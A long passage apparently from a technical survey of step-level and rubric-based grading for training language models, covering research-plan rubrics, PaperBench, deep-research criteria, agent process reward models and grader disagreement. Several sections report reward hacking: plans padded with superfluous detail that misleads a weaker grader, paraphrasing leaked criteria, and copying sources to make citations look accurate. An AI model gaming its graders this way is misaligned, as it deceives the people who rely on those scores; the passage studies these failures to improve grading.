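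The first version of the program answered from a single paragraph it picked from a paper. It misclassified 14 of 48 trials. All 14 had a placebo, and each time the program had missed the paragraph that stated this most clearly. The program failed mainly at finding the evidence, which would not have been clear from the wrong answers alone.

The improved version used two methods. The first listed the groups of patients in the trial and asked whether any was a placebo group, as the developers themselves would have done. The second asked whether each paragraph indicated a placebo, then combined the answers. Accuracy rose from 71% to 98%, almost entirely because of the second method. A grader would probably still have approved of the first method's steps, which imitated human reasoning.

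A simple search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" did nearly as well, at 94%. Describing the placebo was harder, and the keyword search succeeded for only 10% of 20 trials, compared with 65% for the full program. Similar repairs raised accuracy from 53% to 70% on questions about how well patients kept to their treatment, and from 38% to 69% on questions about language-processing papers. Such repairs are guided by known answers, which don't exist for a plan for new research.

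### Criteria from published papers

Goel and colleagues get their criteria from papers whose authors have already solved a problem:

1. Llama-4-Maverick, a language model, reads a paper and picks out up to three new insights. For each one it writes a research goal (the problem the authors faced before they had the insight), 15 criteria for a good plan, and a reference solution.
2. Claude-4-Sonnet cuts the criteria to ten, removing weak and repetitive ones, and scores the quality of each set.
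3. The best set from each paper goes into the dataset.

One of the goals is to improve the documentation that language models read before using software tools. Five of its ten criteria repeat requirements in the goal, such as that the method must be fully automatic. The other five add requirements, such as that the method must learn about the tools by trial and error and must try them in diverse ways.

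The grader is a copy of the original model that doesn't change during training. It can mark its own successor's work because it sees the criteria and the reference solution, which the plan writer does not. For each criterion, the grader finds the relevant part of the plan and lists which of seven general guidelines that part breaks. The guidelines require the plan to cover the whole criterion, give specific details, have no overlooked flaws, justify its choices, avoid needless cost, raise no ethical problems and stay consistent. A criterion counts as met only if the list is empty, so a plan that merely promises to be "fully automatic" should get no credit. The reward is

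reward = (criteria met / total criteria) − penalty,

where the penalty is 1 if the plan exceeds 750 words or ignores the required format, and 0 otherwise. A plan that meets six of ten criteria earns 0.6, or −0.4 if it is too long. Without a limit, training made the plans much longer, since a longer plan is likely to touch on more criteria.

During reinforcement learning, the model writes eight plans for each goal. The ten grades become a single reward for the whole plan, so the credit assignment problem remains.

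Goel and colleagues tested the parts of this reward on a model with 4 billion parameters. Claude-4-Sonnet did the final grading.

| Training | Criteria met |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0% |
| Imitating the reference solutions | 3.4% |
| Reward from general guidelines only | 20.9% |
| Reward from the paper's criteria only | 19.8% |
| Reward from both | 29.7% |

The test applied both the criteria and the guidelines, which favours the last row. The poor result for imitation is more surprising. The model learned the style of the reference solutions but began to miss even requirements stated explicitly in the goal.

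In the main test, 25 machine-learning experts compared plans from a 30-billion-parameter model before and after training. Three experts judged the plans for each of 100 goals, and the work took 225 hours. The experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of the comparisons. All three agreed on only 33 goals, and they preferred the trained model's plan for 31 of those. The average score rose from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10 after training.

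| Question to the experts | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Which plan better meets the stated requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would probably lead to better research outcomes? | 73.4% |
| Which investigation is sounder? | 72.5% |
| Which is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible and less needlessly complex? | 36.4% |

Training therefore made the plans more thorough but also more complicated. One of the seven guidelines was meant to prevent this, but the grader applied it poorly. It rated the plans as increasingly efficient, while Claude-4-Sonnet rated them as less efficient.

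After about 120 rounds of training, the grader's scores for the plans kept rising, but scores from Claude, a stronger model, stopped keeping pace. The plans had begun to include superfluous details that may have misled the weaker grader. Goel and colleagues used the version from round 100, which they could choose only because they had Claude to check the grader's scores. A developer training the strongest available model would need human experts for this check.

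**Medicine and other fields.** The researchers also trained models on medical papers and on preprints from eight subjects, including physics and economics. Three large language models graded the plans, and scores rose by 12% to 22% relative to the untrained model. The model trained on medical papers also improved by 15% on machine-learning goals, and it beat the preprint-trained model on the preprints. The medical model had apparently learned what makes a plan thorough in general, since medical knowledge would hardly help with machine learning.

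No doctors checked the medical plans. On the machine learning plans, where the three graders could be compared with experts, the graders' majority verdict agreed with the experts' at a kappa of only 0.30. Such grades can show an average improvement over hundreds of plans, but they are a weak basis for judging a single plan.

### Criterion leakage

If a criterion repeats the question, a model may be able to meet it by paraphrasing the question. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *PaperGym*, call this *criterion leakage*. They had a language model identify which of each question's criteria could be inferred from the question alone.

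| Dataset | Leaked criteria |
|---|---|
| PaperGym | 3.7% |
| HealthBench | 11.9% |
| RubricHub Science | 17.4% |
| ResearchQA | 19.2% |
| Goel and colleagues, machine learning | 31.3% |
| Goel and colleagues, preprints | 34.1% |

PaperGym reduces leakage by taking the question and the reference answer from different parts of a paper. A language model sorts the paper's content into goal, background, method and experimental design. The question comes only from the goal and background, and the answer only from the method and experiments. Another model writes two lists of grading criteria, one from the question alone and one from the question and answer together, then merges them and keeps the ten most important criteria. About 64% of the final criteria concern the method and 36% the experiments, which earlier datasets mostly left to general guidelines.

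Some leakage is legitimate, because a grader should check for full automation if the goal requires it. Goel and colleagues' guidelines also already deny credit for empty promises. The leakage rate therefore doesn't show how much reward a model could earn by paraphrasing.

Wang and colleagues also compared three versions of a model with 1.7 billion parameters: one trained on PaperGym, one trained in the same way on RubricHub Science, and one untrained. A language model chose the best of their three plans for each of Goel and colleagues' machine-learning goals. It chose the PaperGym version's plan 58.1% of the time, the RubricHub version's 28.2% and the untrained version's 13.7%. PaperGym is the better training set by this measure, but the two datasets differ in other ways besides leakage, and no human experts took part.

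### PaperBench: a tree of weighted sub-tasks

Replicating a published study is easier to grade, because the grader knows what the result should be. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *PaperBench*, gave AI agents 20 machine-learning papers and told them to write the code from scratch and reproduce the results. For each paper, the researchers and one of its authors spent several weeks dividing the work into a tree of requirements. The smallest ones, called leaves, number 8,316 in total, and each gets a pass or a fail. There are three kinds:

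- The code for some part of the study looks correct.
- The code for an experiment has run.
- The results match a finding in the paper.

Any requirement above the leaves gets the weighted average of the scores below it:

score = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where sᵢ is the score of part i and wᵢ its weight. Suppose a small, invented paper has a main experiment and a comparison with an older method.

| Part | Weight | Code (weight 1) | Run (weight 1) | Result (weight 2) | Score |
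|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 3 | Pass | Pass | Fail | 0.50 |
| Comparison | 1 | Pass | Fail | Fail | 0.25 |

The whole replication scores (3 × 0.50 + 1 × 0.25)/4, or about 44%, although it reproduced none of the results. Credit for partial progress is useful for tracking an agent's improvement, but the score doesn't measure the share of results reproduced.

Looking right is weak evidence that code works. PaperBench has a cheaper version that grades only the code. OpenAI's o1 averaged 43.4% on it and 24.4% on the full version, and its scores on the two had a correlation of only 0.48.

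A human expert needs tens of hours to grade one attempt, so a language model does most of the grading, which cost about $66 per attempt in 2025. Starace and colleagues compared the model's grades with those of human experts and obtained an F1 score of 0.83, where 1 means perfect agreement.

In *PaperBench*'s main test in 2025, the best agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21.0%. On three of the papers, people who had or were studying for machine-learning PhDs reached 41.4% after 48 hours, in the best of three attempts, while o1 reached 26.6%. Agents have improved a great deal since. By mid-2026, LLM Stats' *PaperBench* page listed Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 at 63.5%, though this may be a score on the easier, code-only version. Stronger models have come out since then.

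### Grading literature research

In *deep research*, an agent searches the web or scientific papers and writes a long report with citations. The quality of the grading criteria depends heavily on what their writer knows about the subject, and someone writing a fixed list can't foresee everything an agent will find.

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, deal with this by changing the criteria during training. A language model first searches for the question and writes some permanent criteria from what it finds. At each round of training it then compares several of the agent's reports and adds new criteria. Positive ones reward useful information that the existing list doesn't cover. Negative ones penalise bad habits, such as copying passages word for word to make the citations look accurate. The score is

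score = Σ wₖJₖ / (sum of the positive weights),

where Jₖ is 0, 0.5 or 1 depending on how far the report meets criterion k, and the weight wₖ is negative for a bad habit. Suppose two positive criteria have weights of 2 and 1, and copying has a weight of −1. A report that fully meets the first, half meets the second and copies its sources scores (2 + 0.5 − 1)/3 = 0.5.

The program keeps the list short by retaining only the added criteria on which the reports' scores differ most. Like the procedure in *FaithMed*, it drops any criterion that all the reports meet or all fail, so the added criteria can omit an important point that every report misses.

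The resulting model has 8 billion parameters and averages 65.6 on four tests of deep research, about the same as OpenAI's much more expensive Deep Research system (64.9). After imitation training alone, it averaged 53.9. Using changing criteria instead of a fixed list added up to 2 points, so most of the improvement came from training on criteria at all.

In *DEEPRUBRIC*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) collect the evidence before writing the question, reversing the usual order. Their program builds an evidence tree by dividing a topic into ever narrower sub-questions and keeping only those it can support with documents. A language model then works up from the narrowest sub-questions to write one research question and about seven criteria. For example, a branch might lead from patient reminders to their effect after a year, with two studies attached. The question would then cover long-term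 effects, and a criterion would require the finding from those studies.

To test the criteria directly, Zhu and colleagues made corrupted copies of 750 reports, changing three to five facts in each. Graders using criteria from the evidence tree scored the original higher than the corrupted copy in 93.9% of pairs. Graders using criteria that a model had written from the question and a search did so in 86.8%.

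Training also took much less GPU time. The DeepRubric model averaged 68.3 on three tests after 750 GPU hours, while DR Tulu took 9,700 hours to reach 68.2. DR Tulu's longest run, at 27,000 hours, averaged 69.8 on the same tests. Better criteria may not explain the whole difference in training time, because DeepRubric also used a different grader and searched a local collection of documents during training. DeepRubric's questions come from Wikipedia and scientific papers, so they may not resemble what people actually ask.

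**Grading the plan itself.** Both systems mainly grade the finished report, so a bad search plan loses points only if the report suffers. Hussain, Wu and Lu (2026), in *DecomposeR*, give the plan its own reward. A planner draws a graph with three kinds of node. Search nodes contain queries, aggregate nodes combine what several searches found, and one answer node produces the report. The planner sees the first search results and can revise the graph before a second component, the answerer, carries it out. The planner's reward is

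R = V × (a × coverage + b × search quality + c × graph structure),

where V is 1 for a valid graph and 0 otherwise, and a, b and c are fixed weights. For coverage, a program compares each criterion with every search and aggregate node and takes the closest match in meaning. Search quality rewards relevant queries that don't overlap. Graph structure rewards having many searches, using evidence in more than one place, and bringing different strands together.

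This comes closer to step grading than the other methods, because it judges the plan before anyone has written a report. But the reward measures a plan's form better than its soundness. A search for "how long reminder studies last" may closely match the criterion "reports how long the effect of reminders lasts" yet find nothing useful. Hussain and colleagues acknowledge that matching by similarity can give too much credit to incomplete content. Part of the reward is 1 − 1/k for k searches, so a plan with four searches scores higher on this part than a plan with two, even if two would be enough.

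Training the planner first and the answerer second gave a score of 41.8 on DeepResearchBench, compared with 37.1 when both learned together from the final report alone. To check that the plans themselves had improved, Hussain and colleagues had GPT-4.1 carry out plans from both versions. It scored 39.8 with the separately trained planner's plans and 37.5 with the jointly trained planner's. So grading the plan did help, though DeepRubric (43.6) and DR Tulu (45.4) score higher on the same test with the same base model. Those two were trained on about six times as many questions, so the scores don't show which kind of grading is better.

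### Sound plans that the authors did not choose

A published paper shows one way to solve a problem, so criteria taken from it can penalise other solutions. To improve tool documentation, for example, someone might propose collecting the errors that language models make in everyday use and rewriting the instructions to prevent them. This plan uses feedback from real use, as the goal requires, but it includes no deliberate trial and error and no mechanism for trying the tools in diverse ways. It could therefore lose two of its ten points without having a flaw.

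As in diagnosis, hindsight is also a problem, because the authors learned some of what mattered only by doing the research. Goel and colleagues told their model to avoid outcomes that nobody could predict. The experts rated 84% of the criteria as at least necessary for a good plan.

Reducing leakage may make this worse, because a criterion that can't be inferred from the question is more likely to reflect a choice the authors made. Wang and colleagues recognise that a question can have many valid plans, and they advise against training a model to imitate one reference answer. But their program is also given that answer when it ranks criteria by importance.

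One of their own experiments suggests that the authors' answer is less essential than it seems. When they trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model on criteria written from the question alone, it scored 13.2 for innovation and 10.2 for experimental design, compared with 12.3 and 9.3 for criteria written from the question and answer. Using both lists gave 14.2 and 10.5. The differences are small, but the criteria written without the answer were at least as useful for training.

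The experts' preference for the trained model's plans is also reassuring, since they would probably not have preferred them if the reward had mainly trained the model to copy the authors' choices. But the experts compared two versions of one model, and both may have written fairly conventional plans. A more direct test would take two good papers that solved the same problem differently and grade each paper's plan by the other's criteria. If both plans scored badly, the criteria would be measuring resemblance to the authors' approach.

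The objection doesn't apply to PaperBench, because its task is to follow what the authors did. For new research, the simplest remedy is to write criteria about what a plan must achieve. For example, "Has a way to find errors in the documentation" allows more approaches than "explores the tools by trial and error". Where several papers address one problem, a developer could also make a list of criteria from each and give a plan the highest score it gets on any list. DR Tulu's positive criteria could also help, since they can reward a strength that appears in a response but not in the original list. However, they would help an unconventional plan only if the model that writes the criteria recognises the unfamiliar idea as a strength.

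## Agent tasks

An agent's work is already divided into steps. The agent takes an action, such as clicking a link or running a test, and the environment returns an observation, such as a new page or an error message, before the agent acts again. Researchers call the full sequence of actions and observations a *trajectory*. Grading each step is especially attractive for agents because trajectories can run to hundreds of actions. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, found that a single pass or fail grade becomes less informative as the number of steps grows.

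An agent's steps can be hard to grade even when the boundaries between them are clear. In one turn, an agent may interpret a search result, do a calculation and choose its next tool, and it can get one of these wrong and the others right. Some errors are harmless, since an agent that clicks on the wrong link can usually go back, but it can't unsend an email and may be unable to recover a deleted file. As Oh, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, irreversible actions are also a problem for rollout-based labels, which require returning to the same point and continuing from it many times.

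### Promise and progress

Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, argue that actions in agent tasks have no clear-cut correctness, so a grader should ask how close the agent is to its goal and whether the last action helped. The *promise* of an action is the expected outcome if the agent takes it and then carries on as usual. *Progress* is how far the action changed that expectation:

promise = Q(s, a)

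progress = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where s is the agent's situation, a is the action, and V(s) is the expected outcome before the agent chooses. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, promise is the chance of success, which is also what *Math-Shepherd*'s soft label estimates for a step in mathematics.

Suppose a shop's AI agent has to refund a customer who paid twice for one order, and it starts with a 50% chance of success. This and the other probabilities in the example are invented.

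| Action | Promise | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Searches for the customer's orders | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| 2. Opens the wrong order | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| 3. Goes back to the list | 0.60 | +0.05 |
| 4. Opens the right order | 0.85 | +0.25 |
| 5. Refunds both payments instead of one | 0 | −0.85 |

Outcome grading gives all five actions the same bad grade, including the one that found the right order. The first-error rule fails every action from action 2 onwards. Progress scoring gives the detour a small loss, which the agent immediately recovers, and assigns nearly all the blame to the refund. The five progress scores add up to −0.50, which is the final outcome minus the chance of success at the start, so an agent can't raise its total by taking a detour and then recovering from it.

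Promise alone can mislead because it depends on how likely the agent already was to succeed. If the agent had opened an irrelevant help page after action 4 and its chance of success had fallen to 0.75, that action would still have had higher promise than the useful search in action 1.

Progress in the table is the change in promise from one action to the next, as in Xi and colleagues' method. This is accurate only if the agent can predict what each action will return. Suppose a good search has a promise of 0.60, but a database fault hides half the orders and the chance of success drops to 0.30. If the agent's next action raises that chance to 0.35, the true progress is +0.05, but the calculation gives −0.25 because it includes the drop caused by the fault.

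Both scores also measure value, which has the same weakness here as in medicine. If the outcome depends only on whether the money arrives, an agent that skips the identity check may score higher than one that does it.

### AgentPRM

AgentPRM is a process reward model that predicts promise, with an extra term in its training for progress. Let mₜ be the predicted promise of action t and qₜ the training target. Training minimises

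½(mₜ − qₜ)² + β[(mₜ − mₜ₋₁) − (qₜ − qₜ₋₁)]²,

with β set to 1. If the model rates two neighbouring actions 0.1 too high, it still gets the progress between them right, and the second term adds nothing. If it rates one 0.1 too high and the other 0.1 too low, the progress is off by 0.2, and the second term penalises this.

The targets come from 16 complete attempts at each task. The last action's target is the actual outcome. For earlier actions, the target combines that outcome with the model's own predictions for later actions, a technique called temporal-difference learning. This method doesn't require restarting the task from the middle. Labelling by rollouts used 1.5 to 2.8 times as many tokens and gave worse results.

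Xi and colleagues tested AgentPRM on WebShop (a simulated shopping site), BabyAI (moving objects around a grid) and TextCraft (making items from Minecraft recipes). At each step of the largest search, the agent proposed eight next actions for each unfinished attempt, and the reward model kept the eight most promising of the resulting attempts. The table shows results for an agent with 3 billion parameters. The BabyAI figures are average rewards, and the others are success rates.

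| Method | WebShop | BabyAI | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating experts, no search | 46.0 | 67.4 | 29.8 |
| Search with an outcome reward model | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |
| Search with a promise-only model | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
| Search with AgentPRM | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

Each test had only about 100 tasks, so AgentPRM's lead over the promise-only model on BabyAI could be due to chance, but its lead on WebShop is too large for that. The search also puts the outcome reward model at a disadvantage, because that model has to judge unfinished attempts after learning from finished ones. With a smaller agent, searching more widely increased this disadvantage. WebShop success fell from 19.5% to 8.0% with the outcome reward model, but rose from 30.5% to 62.5% with AgentPRM. However, AgentPRM also did better when the reward models only had to choose among finished attempts.

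This kind of search requires several copies of the environment, which is possible with a simulated shop but not with a real bank account. Training an agent with AgentPRM beforehand avoids the need for copies, but the evidence that such training helps is weaker. Xi and colleagues report that training with AgentPRM led to steadier improvement than training with other reward models on two of their tests. When *ATTNSR* (2026) adapted AgentPRM to train an agent for ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the agent completed 252 of 274 tasks, compared with 250 for an agent trained only on outcomes.

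(A different method, from *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), is also called AgentPRM.)

### Comparing actions taken from the same state

*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces GiGPO, a method for getting step signals without a reward model. The agent attempts each task eight times, and different attempts often reach the same state, such as the same page of search results. GiGPO finds these shared states and compares what happened after each action taken there.

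In one example from the GiGPO paper, an agent on a results page opens the wrong item, goes back, opens the right one and buys it. In another attempt, the agent clicks "next page" from the same results and never finds the right item. GiGPO gives each click the reward that eventually followed, reduced for every step of delay. With a reduction of 10% per step, the clicks would score as follows.

| Click on the results page | Delayed reward | Difference from the average |
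|---|---|---|
| Right item | 0.90 | +0.36 |
| Wrong item | 0.73 | +0.19 |
| Next page | 0 | −0.54 |

The order is sensible, but the wrong item gets positive credit because the agent recovered after choosing it. More attempts from the same page would make the comparison fairer. GiGPO adds this step score to an ordinary score for the whole attempt, and removing either one made results clearly worse.

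The extra calculation adds about half a second to a six-minute training round. But GiGPO can score steps only when states repeat exactly. More than 65% of states repeated in ALFWorld, but two agents editing the same program may never produce the same files. If no state repeats, only outcome grading is left. Feng and colleagues suggest grouping similar states, but leave this to future work.

### Tracing the agent's attention

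*ATTNSR* uses the agent's *attention* weights to estimate which steps mattered. These weights determine how much a language model draws on each earlier part of the text as it writes. The method starts at the final step and follows the weights backwards. If the last step drew heavily on step 9, and step 9 on step 4, then step 4 receives some relevance too. The method also reduces the advantage recent steps would otherwise have.

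The reward for an intermediate step k is

sₖ = 0.25 × C × (R − R̄) × pₖ,

where R is the outcome, R̄ is a running average of recent outcomes, pₖ is the step's share of the relevance, and C, between 0 and 1, measures how clear and consistent the attention pattern is. The final outcome keeps its own reward. If the agent has been succeeding 90% of the time, the intermediate steps of a successful attempt share at most 0.025, and those of a failed one share a penalty of up to 0.225.

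Attention can show that a later step used an earlier one, but not that the earlier step was good. In the refund example, the agent probably attended closely to the right order when it refunded both payments. The step of opening that order could therefore receive much of the penalty, even though it was the agent's most useful step.

On ALFWorld, the method still reduced failures from 24 tasks to 8. A control that only gave later steps more reward achieved less than a fifth of the gain, so extra rewards along the way don't explain the benefit on their own. The table compares success rates for GiGPO and ATTNSR on the same 7-billion-parameter model. ScienceWorld simulates simple experiments.

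| Method | Test | Outcome rewards only | With step signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | ALFWorld | 77.6% | 90.2% |
| GiGPO | WebShop | 66.1% | 75.2% |
| ATTNSR | ALFWorld | 91.2% | 97.1% |
| ATTNSR | WebShop | 40.2% | 41.0% |
| ATTNSR | ScienceWorld | 28.6% | 30.9% |

Only the ALFWorld gain from ATTNSR is statistically reliable, but it comes from one training run per method, while the GiGPO figures are averages of three runs. A method that used a language model to judge each turn solved one fewer ALFWorld task than ATTNSR.

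On ALFWorld, ATTNSR's outcome-only agent did slightly better than GiGPO's agent with step signals, though the two studies used different training algorithms and settings. The apparent gain from step signals therefore depends a good deal on how well the developers trained the outcome-only agent used for comparison.

### Progress Advantage

Oh and colleagues found a step score in models that developers have already trained. Since reinforcement learning makes well-rewarded actions more likely, an action's change in probability is a clue to its value. They define the *progress advantage* as

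A(s, a) = β log [π(a | s) / π₀(a | s)],

where π is the model after reinforcement learning, π₀ is a reference model from before it, and β is a constant. Suppose the original model would have asked for a booking number 10% of the time and the trained model does so 40% of the time. The ratio is 4, and the action gets a positive score. An action that training made rarer gets a negative one.

They prove that if training has found the best possible behaviour, this equals the action's progress, as defined above but with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Unlike AgentPRM's calculation, the proof allows for unpredictable observations. Real training doesn't reach that optimum. Developers also seldom release the exact reference model, so Oh and colleagues mostly used the published base model instead.

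The method scores attempts without training any model, so there is no gain over outcome-only training to report. Oh and colleagues used it to pick the best of eight attempts on four tests, including WebShop and airline customer service. The table shows average success rates.

| How the attempt was chosen | Gemma4-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| At random, on average | 33.1% | 54.7% |
| Khalifa and colleagues' critic (14 billion parameters) | 33.6% | 54.9% |
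| Progress advantage | 38.8% | 62.1% |
| Perfect choice | 45.4% | 67.5% |

The critic, trained on mathematics, was hardly better than chance. Progress advantage achieved 40% to 60% of the possible improvement without any step labels, but about three quarters of its gain over a random choice came from WebShop and the airline test. On the other two tests, it did no better than a single attempt in which the model always chose its most likely next word. Oh and colleagues also chose the best way of combining the token scores separately for each setting, which inflates the results. A single rule for all settings still beat the alternatives.

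Progress advantage works best as a low-effort check on recorded attempts, including those with irreversible actions, because nobody has to repeat them. It can't detect a bad habit that the original training rewarded.

### Grading what an action produced

All these methods give one score to a whole action. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (Xu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) instead grades *artifacts*, things an agent produces that a program can check, such as a quotation, an equation or a version of some code. A single turn may contain several. The verifier applies fixed rules to each one, for example checking that a quotation appears in the cited source, and credits the result to the turn that produced it. In the refund example, it could compare the amount refunded with the payment records.

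The reward for turn t is

rₜ = w × (outcome, if t is the last turn) + (1 − w) × (score of the artifacts from turn t).

For the first 50 training updates, w is 1 and only outcomes count. After that, the program draws w at random between 0 and 1 for each question. The artifact scores are most useful when all the attempts at a question succeed or all fail, because outcomes then can't be used to rank the attempts.

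On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on outcomes scored 57.7%. Adding a language model's grades for each step raised this to 58.3%, and adding the verifier's scores raised it to 60.2%. Checking the evidence against passages that people had marked as relevant gave 61.4%, so the verifier's automatic rules achieved most of the gain without those marked passages.

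The same experiment shows that process rewards alone can achieve little. Trained with the human-marked passages but no outcome reward, the model scored 47.3%, compared with 46.8% before training. It apparently learned to find the evidence but not to answer the question.

A check establishes only what its rule tests. A quotation can be genuine but irrelevant. Xu and colleagues' rules for images confirm that the agent looked at a particular region, but not that it understood what was there. On visual mathematics problems, the language-model grader did slightly better, at 35.2% against 34.5%.

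### Using step scores only to decide where to sample

An agent can't exploit a step score that never enters its reward. In *Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) use step scores only to choose which unfinished attempts deserve more sampling. For software tasks, their method works as follows:

1. The agent starts four attempts at a task.
2. After every 13 turns, a process reward model or a language model scores each unfinished attempt.
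3. The two best attempts each split into two continuations. Attempts that score far below the median, or that repeat one action six times, stop.
4. When all the attempts have ended, training rewards them by outcome.

They trained a 4-billion-parameter agent and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 real bug reports and other issues from software projects. They also trained a smaller model on FrozenLake, a game in which the player must cross a grid without falling into holes.

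| Training | SWE-bench Verified | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 22.2% | 66.5% |
| Attempts split at random | 24.8% | 56.3% |
| Attempts split by step score | 27.2% | 75.8% |

On SWE-bench, splitting attempts at random achieved about half the gain, so the step scores accounted for only 2.4 points, or 12 issues. The result also depended on the settings. When only the best attempt was split into three continuations, the success rate was 22.0%, no better than with independent attempts. The scores mattered more in FrozenLake, where the scorer could measure the distance to the goal.

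Li and colleagues acknowledge that their process reward model may favour actions with long responses. The agent earns no direct reward for writing more, but the bias can still affect which attempts it learns from. Step scores also affect rewards indirectly, because stopped attempts stay in the training data, nearly always as failures. A bad step score can therefore end an attempt that would have succeeded and give it a bad grade. Removing the stopped attempts lowered success from 27.2% to 25.8%, which suggests that most of them were poor.

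### Process rewards for software work

Software is a good field for step grading because tests can measure progress partway through. Han, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-TRACE*, take advantage of this by planting bugs in working programs. They know where each bug is, how to repair it and which tests it breaks. While a strong model demonstrates a repair, it proposes several possible actions at every step: locating the fault, inspecting code, editing, testing or summarising. A program then scores each action:

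score = λ₁(tests) + λ₂(location) + λ₃(repair) + λ₄(information) − λ₅(length) − λ₆(repetition).

An action scores higher if it improves the test results, moves closer to the faulty code, resembles the known repair or reveals something useful. It scores lower if it is long or repeats an earlier action, such as rereading a file. The highest-scoring action becomes the next step of the demonstration, and the rejected ones can be used as examples of worse choices when training a process reward model.

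A second pass deletes actions that the repair didn't need, and the agent learns to imitate what remains. During reinforcement learning, a separate model grades the agent's intermediate steps against a rubric. When the trained agent works on a new problem, the system uses the same rubric-based grading to discard weak actions before the agent carries them out. Han and colleagues report that the complete system substantially improved the performance of models with 4 and 30 billion parameters on SWE-bench Verified. This result supports the combination more than any one kind of step grade.

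Rewarding an agent for matching the known repair can penalise a different repair that works equally well, much as grading against a court's judgment can penalise a sound dissent. *AgentLens* (2026) reduces this problem when evaluating software agents by building its reference from several successful solutions. Deleting detours also has a drawback, because it leaves the agent with few examples of how to recover from a mistake.

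Shorter trajectories may also make progress look better than it is. Chen and colleagues warn that the signals used to train agents and those used to evaluate them may share assumptions about what counts as progress. An agent that has learned not to reread files will score well on any measure that penalises rereading, whether or not its repairs are better.

### Step labels from planning problems

Some tasks have rules so complete that a program can calculate the right label for every action. In *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, Pisano and Navigli (2026) use puzzles and transport problems written in a formal planning language. A planning program finds a shortest solution from each state, and another program uses the result to grade possible actions.

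| Action | Reward |
|---|---|
| Breaks the rules, so the agent can't carry it out | 0 |
| Makes the goal unreachable | 0.25 |
| Forces the best remaining plan to return to an earlier state | 0.5 |
| Allowed, but not part of any shortest plan | 0.75 |
| Part of a shortest plan | 1 |

These labels distinguish a recoverable detour from a dead end, which a right-or-wrong label doesn't. Opening the wrong order would score 0.5, and refunding both payments would score 0.25. But the scale ranks dead ends above actions that the rules forbid. The opposite order would make more sense for an agent working with real money, because an irreversible wrong payment does harm, while a payment the bank refuses does none.

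Pisano and Navigli produced almost a million labelled steps from 14,714 planning problems, translated them into plain English and added them to existing training data for process reward models. Adding the planning data to PRM800K raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on ProcessBench from 60.6 to 62.9, and adding it to the noisier Math-Shepherd data raised the score from 30.4 to 44.0. On MR-Ben, which asks models to find mistakes in several subjects, adding the planning data to PRM800K raised the model's average outside mathematics from 27.6 to 33.5 and its score in medicine from 23.9 to 30.0.

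Learning when an action violates its preconditions may help a model notice unjustified assumptions elsewhere. However, these tests contain written reasoning, not records of agents at work, so they don't show that the labels would help train an agent. Few websites or offices have rules complete enough for a planning program to calculate new labels.

### Finding the action that caused a failure

Developers who want to repair an agent need to know where it went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark for this built from failed tasks in which several agents worked together. A model has to name the agent most responsible and the exact step of the error. For *TRAIL* (2025), Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues had people mark the errors in 148 long records of agents' work. The best model they tested, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%. Models have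 improved a great deal since then, so this score is a poor guide to what current ones can do.

Oh and colleagues tested progress advantage on the Who&When benchmark in 2026, blaming each failure on the step with the lowest score. The benchmark was still hard for general reward models and even for AgenTracer, a model trained to find such errors. Without training for the task, progress advantage came close to AgenTracer's accuracy on hand-designed systems.

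In the example above, the lowest progress score would correctly identify the refund as the fatal action. That score is less helpful if an agent misreads the shop's refund policy at the start and acts on the mistake twenty steps later. A perfect estimate of promise would fall at the misreading, but a grader who missed the mistake would lower the estimate only when the agent paid the refund.

Sometimes more than one step is to blame for a failure. If one agent passes on the wrong amount and a second pays it without the required check, either could have prevented the loss. Two careful people might blame different steps, and a benchmark with one right answer would mark one of them wrong.

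## How far graders agree

When two graders give the same step different grades, the labels alone don't show why. Suppose the doctor treating the man with chest pain does repeat the troponin test, finds it normal and sends him home. One invented grader passes this decision and another fails it. There are three likely explanations:

- *A slip.* One grader overlooked the line reporting the second test and would change the grade if someone pointed it out.
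- *A vague criterion.* The criterion reads "Tests adequately before discharge". One grader takes this to mean two troponin tests, while the other also expects a scan of the heart.
- *A difference of professional opinion.* Both graders read the whole note and understand the criterion in the same way, but one would keep a 58-year-old man in hospital overnight and the other would not.

Graders' slips do the least harm in training because they are roughly random and mostly cancel out over many labels, though the model needs more data to learn the same thing. A vague criterion produces consistent differences between graders, and a model trained on their labels learns a mixture of their readings. Fixing this requires rewriting the criterion and grading the work again, rather than hiring more graders. When professionals differ in opinion, the disagreement isn't an error, and a single label teaches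 the model that a defensible decision is wrong.

A developer can partly separate these causes by experiment. If graders change their own grades when they see the same item weeks later, the cause is probably a slip or wavering judgement. If disagreement falls after someone rewrites the criterion, the wording was at fault. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study in which pathologists examined the same breast biopsies twice. They repeated their own diagnosis of atypia, a borderline finding, only 53% of the time. Studies of AI graders seldom include such a retest.

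### Freedom of expression cases in Strasbourg

The European Court of Human Rights uses a four-step test when someone complains that a state has violated their freedom of expression:

1. Did the state interfere with this freedom?
2. Did the interference have a basis in law?
3. Did it serve a legitimate aim, such as preventing crime?
4. Was it necessary in a democratic society?

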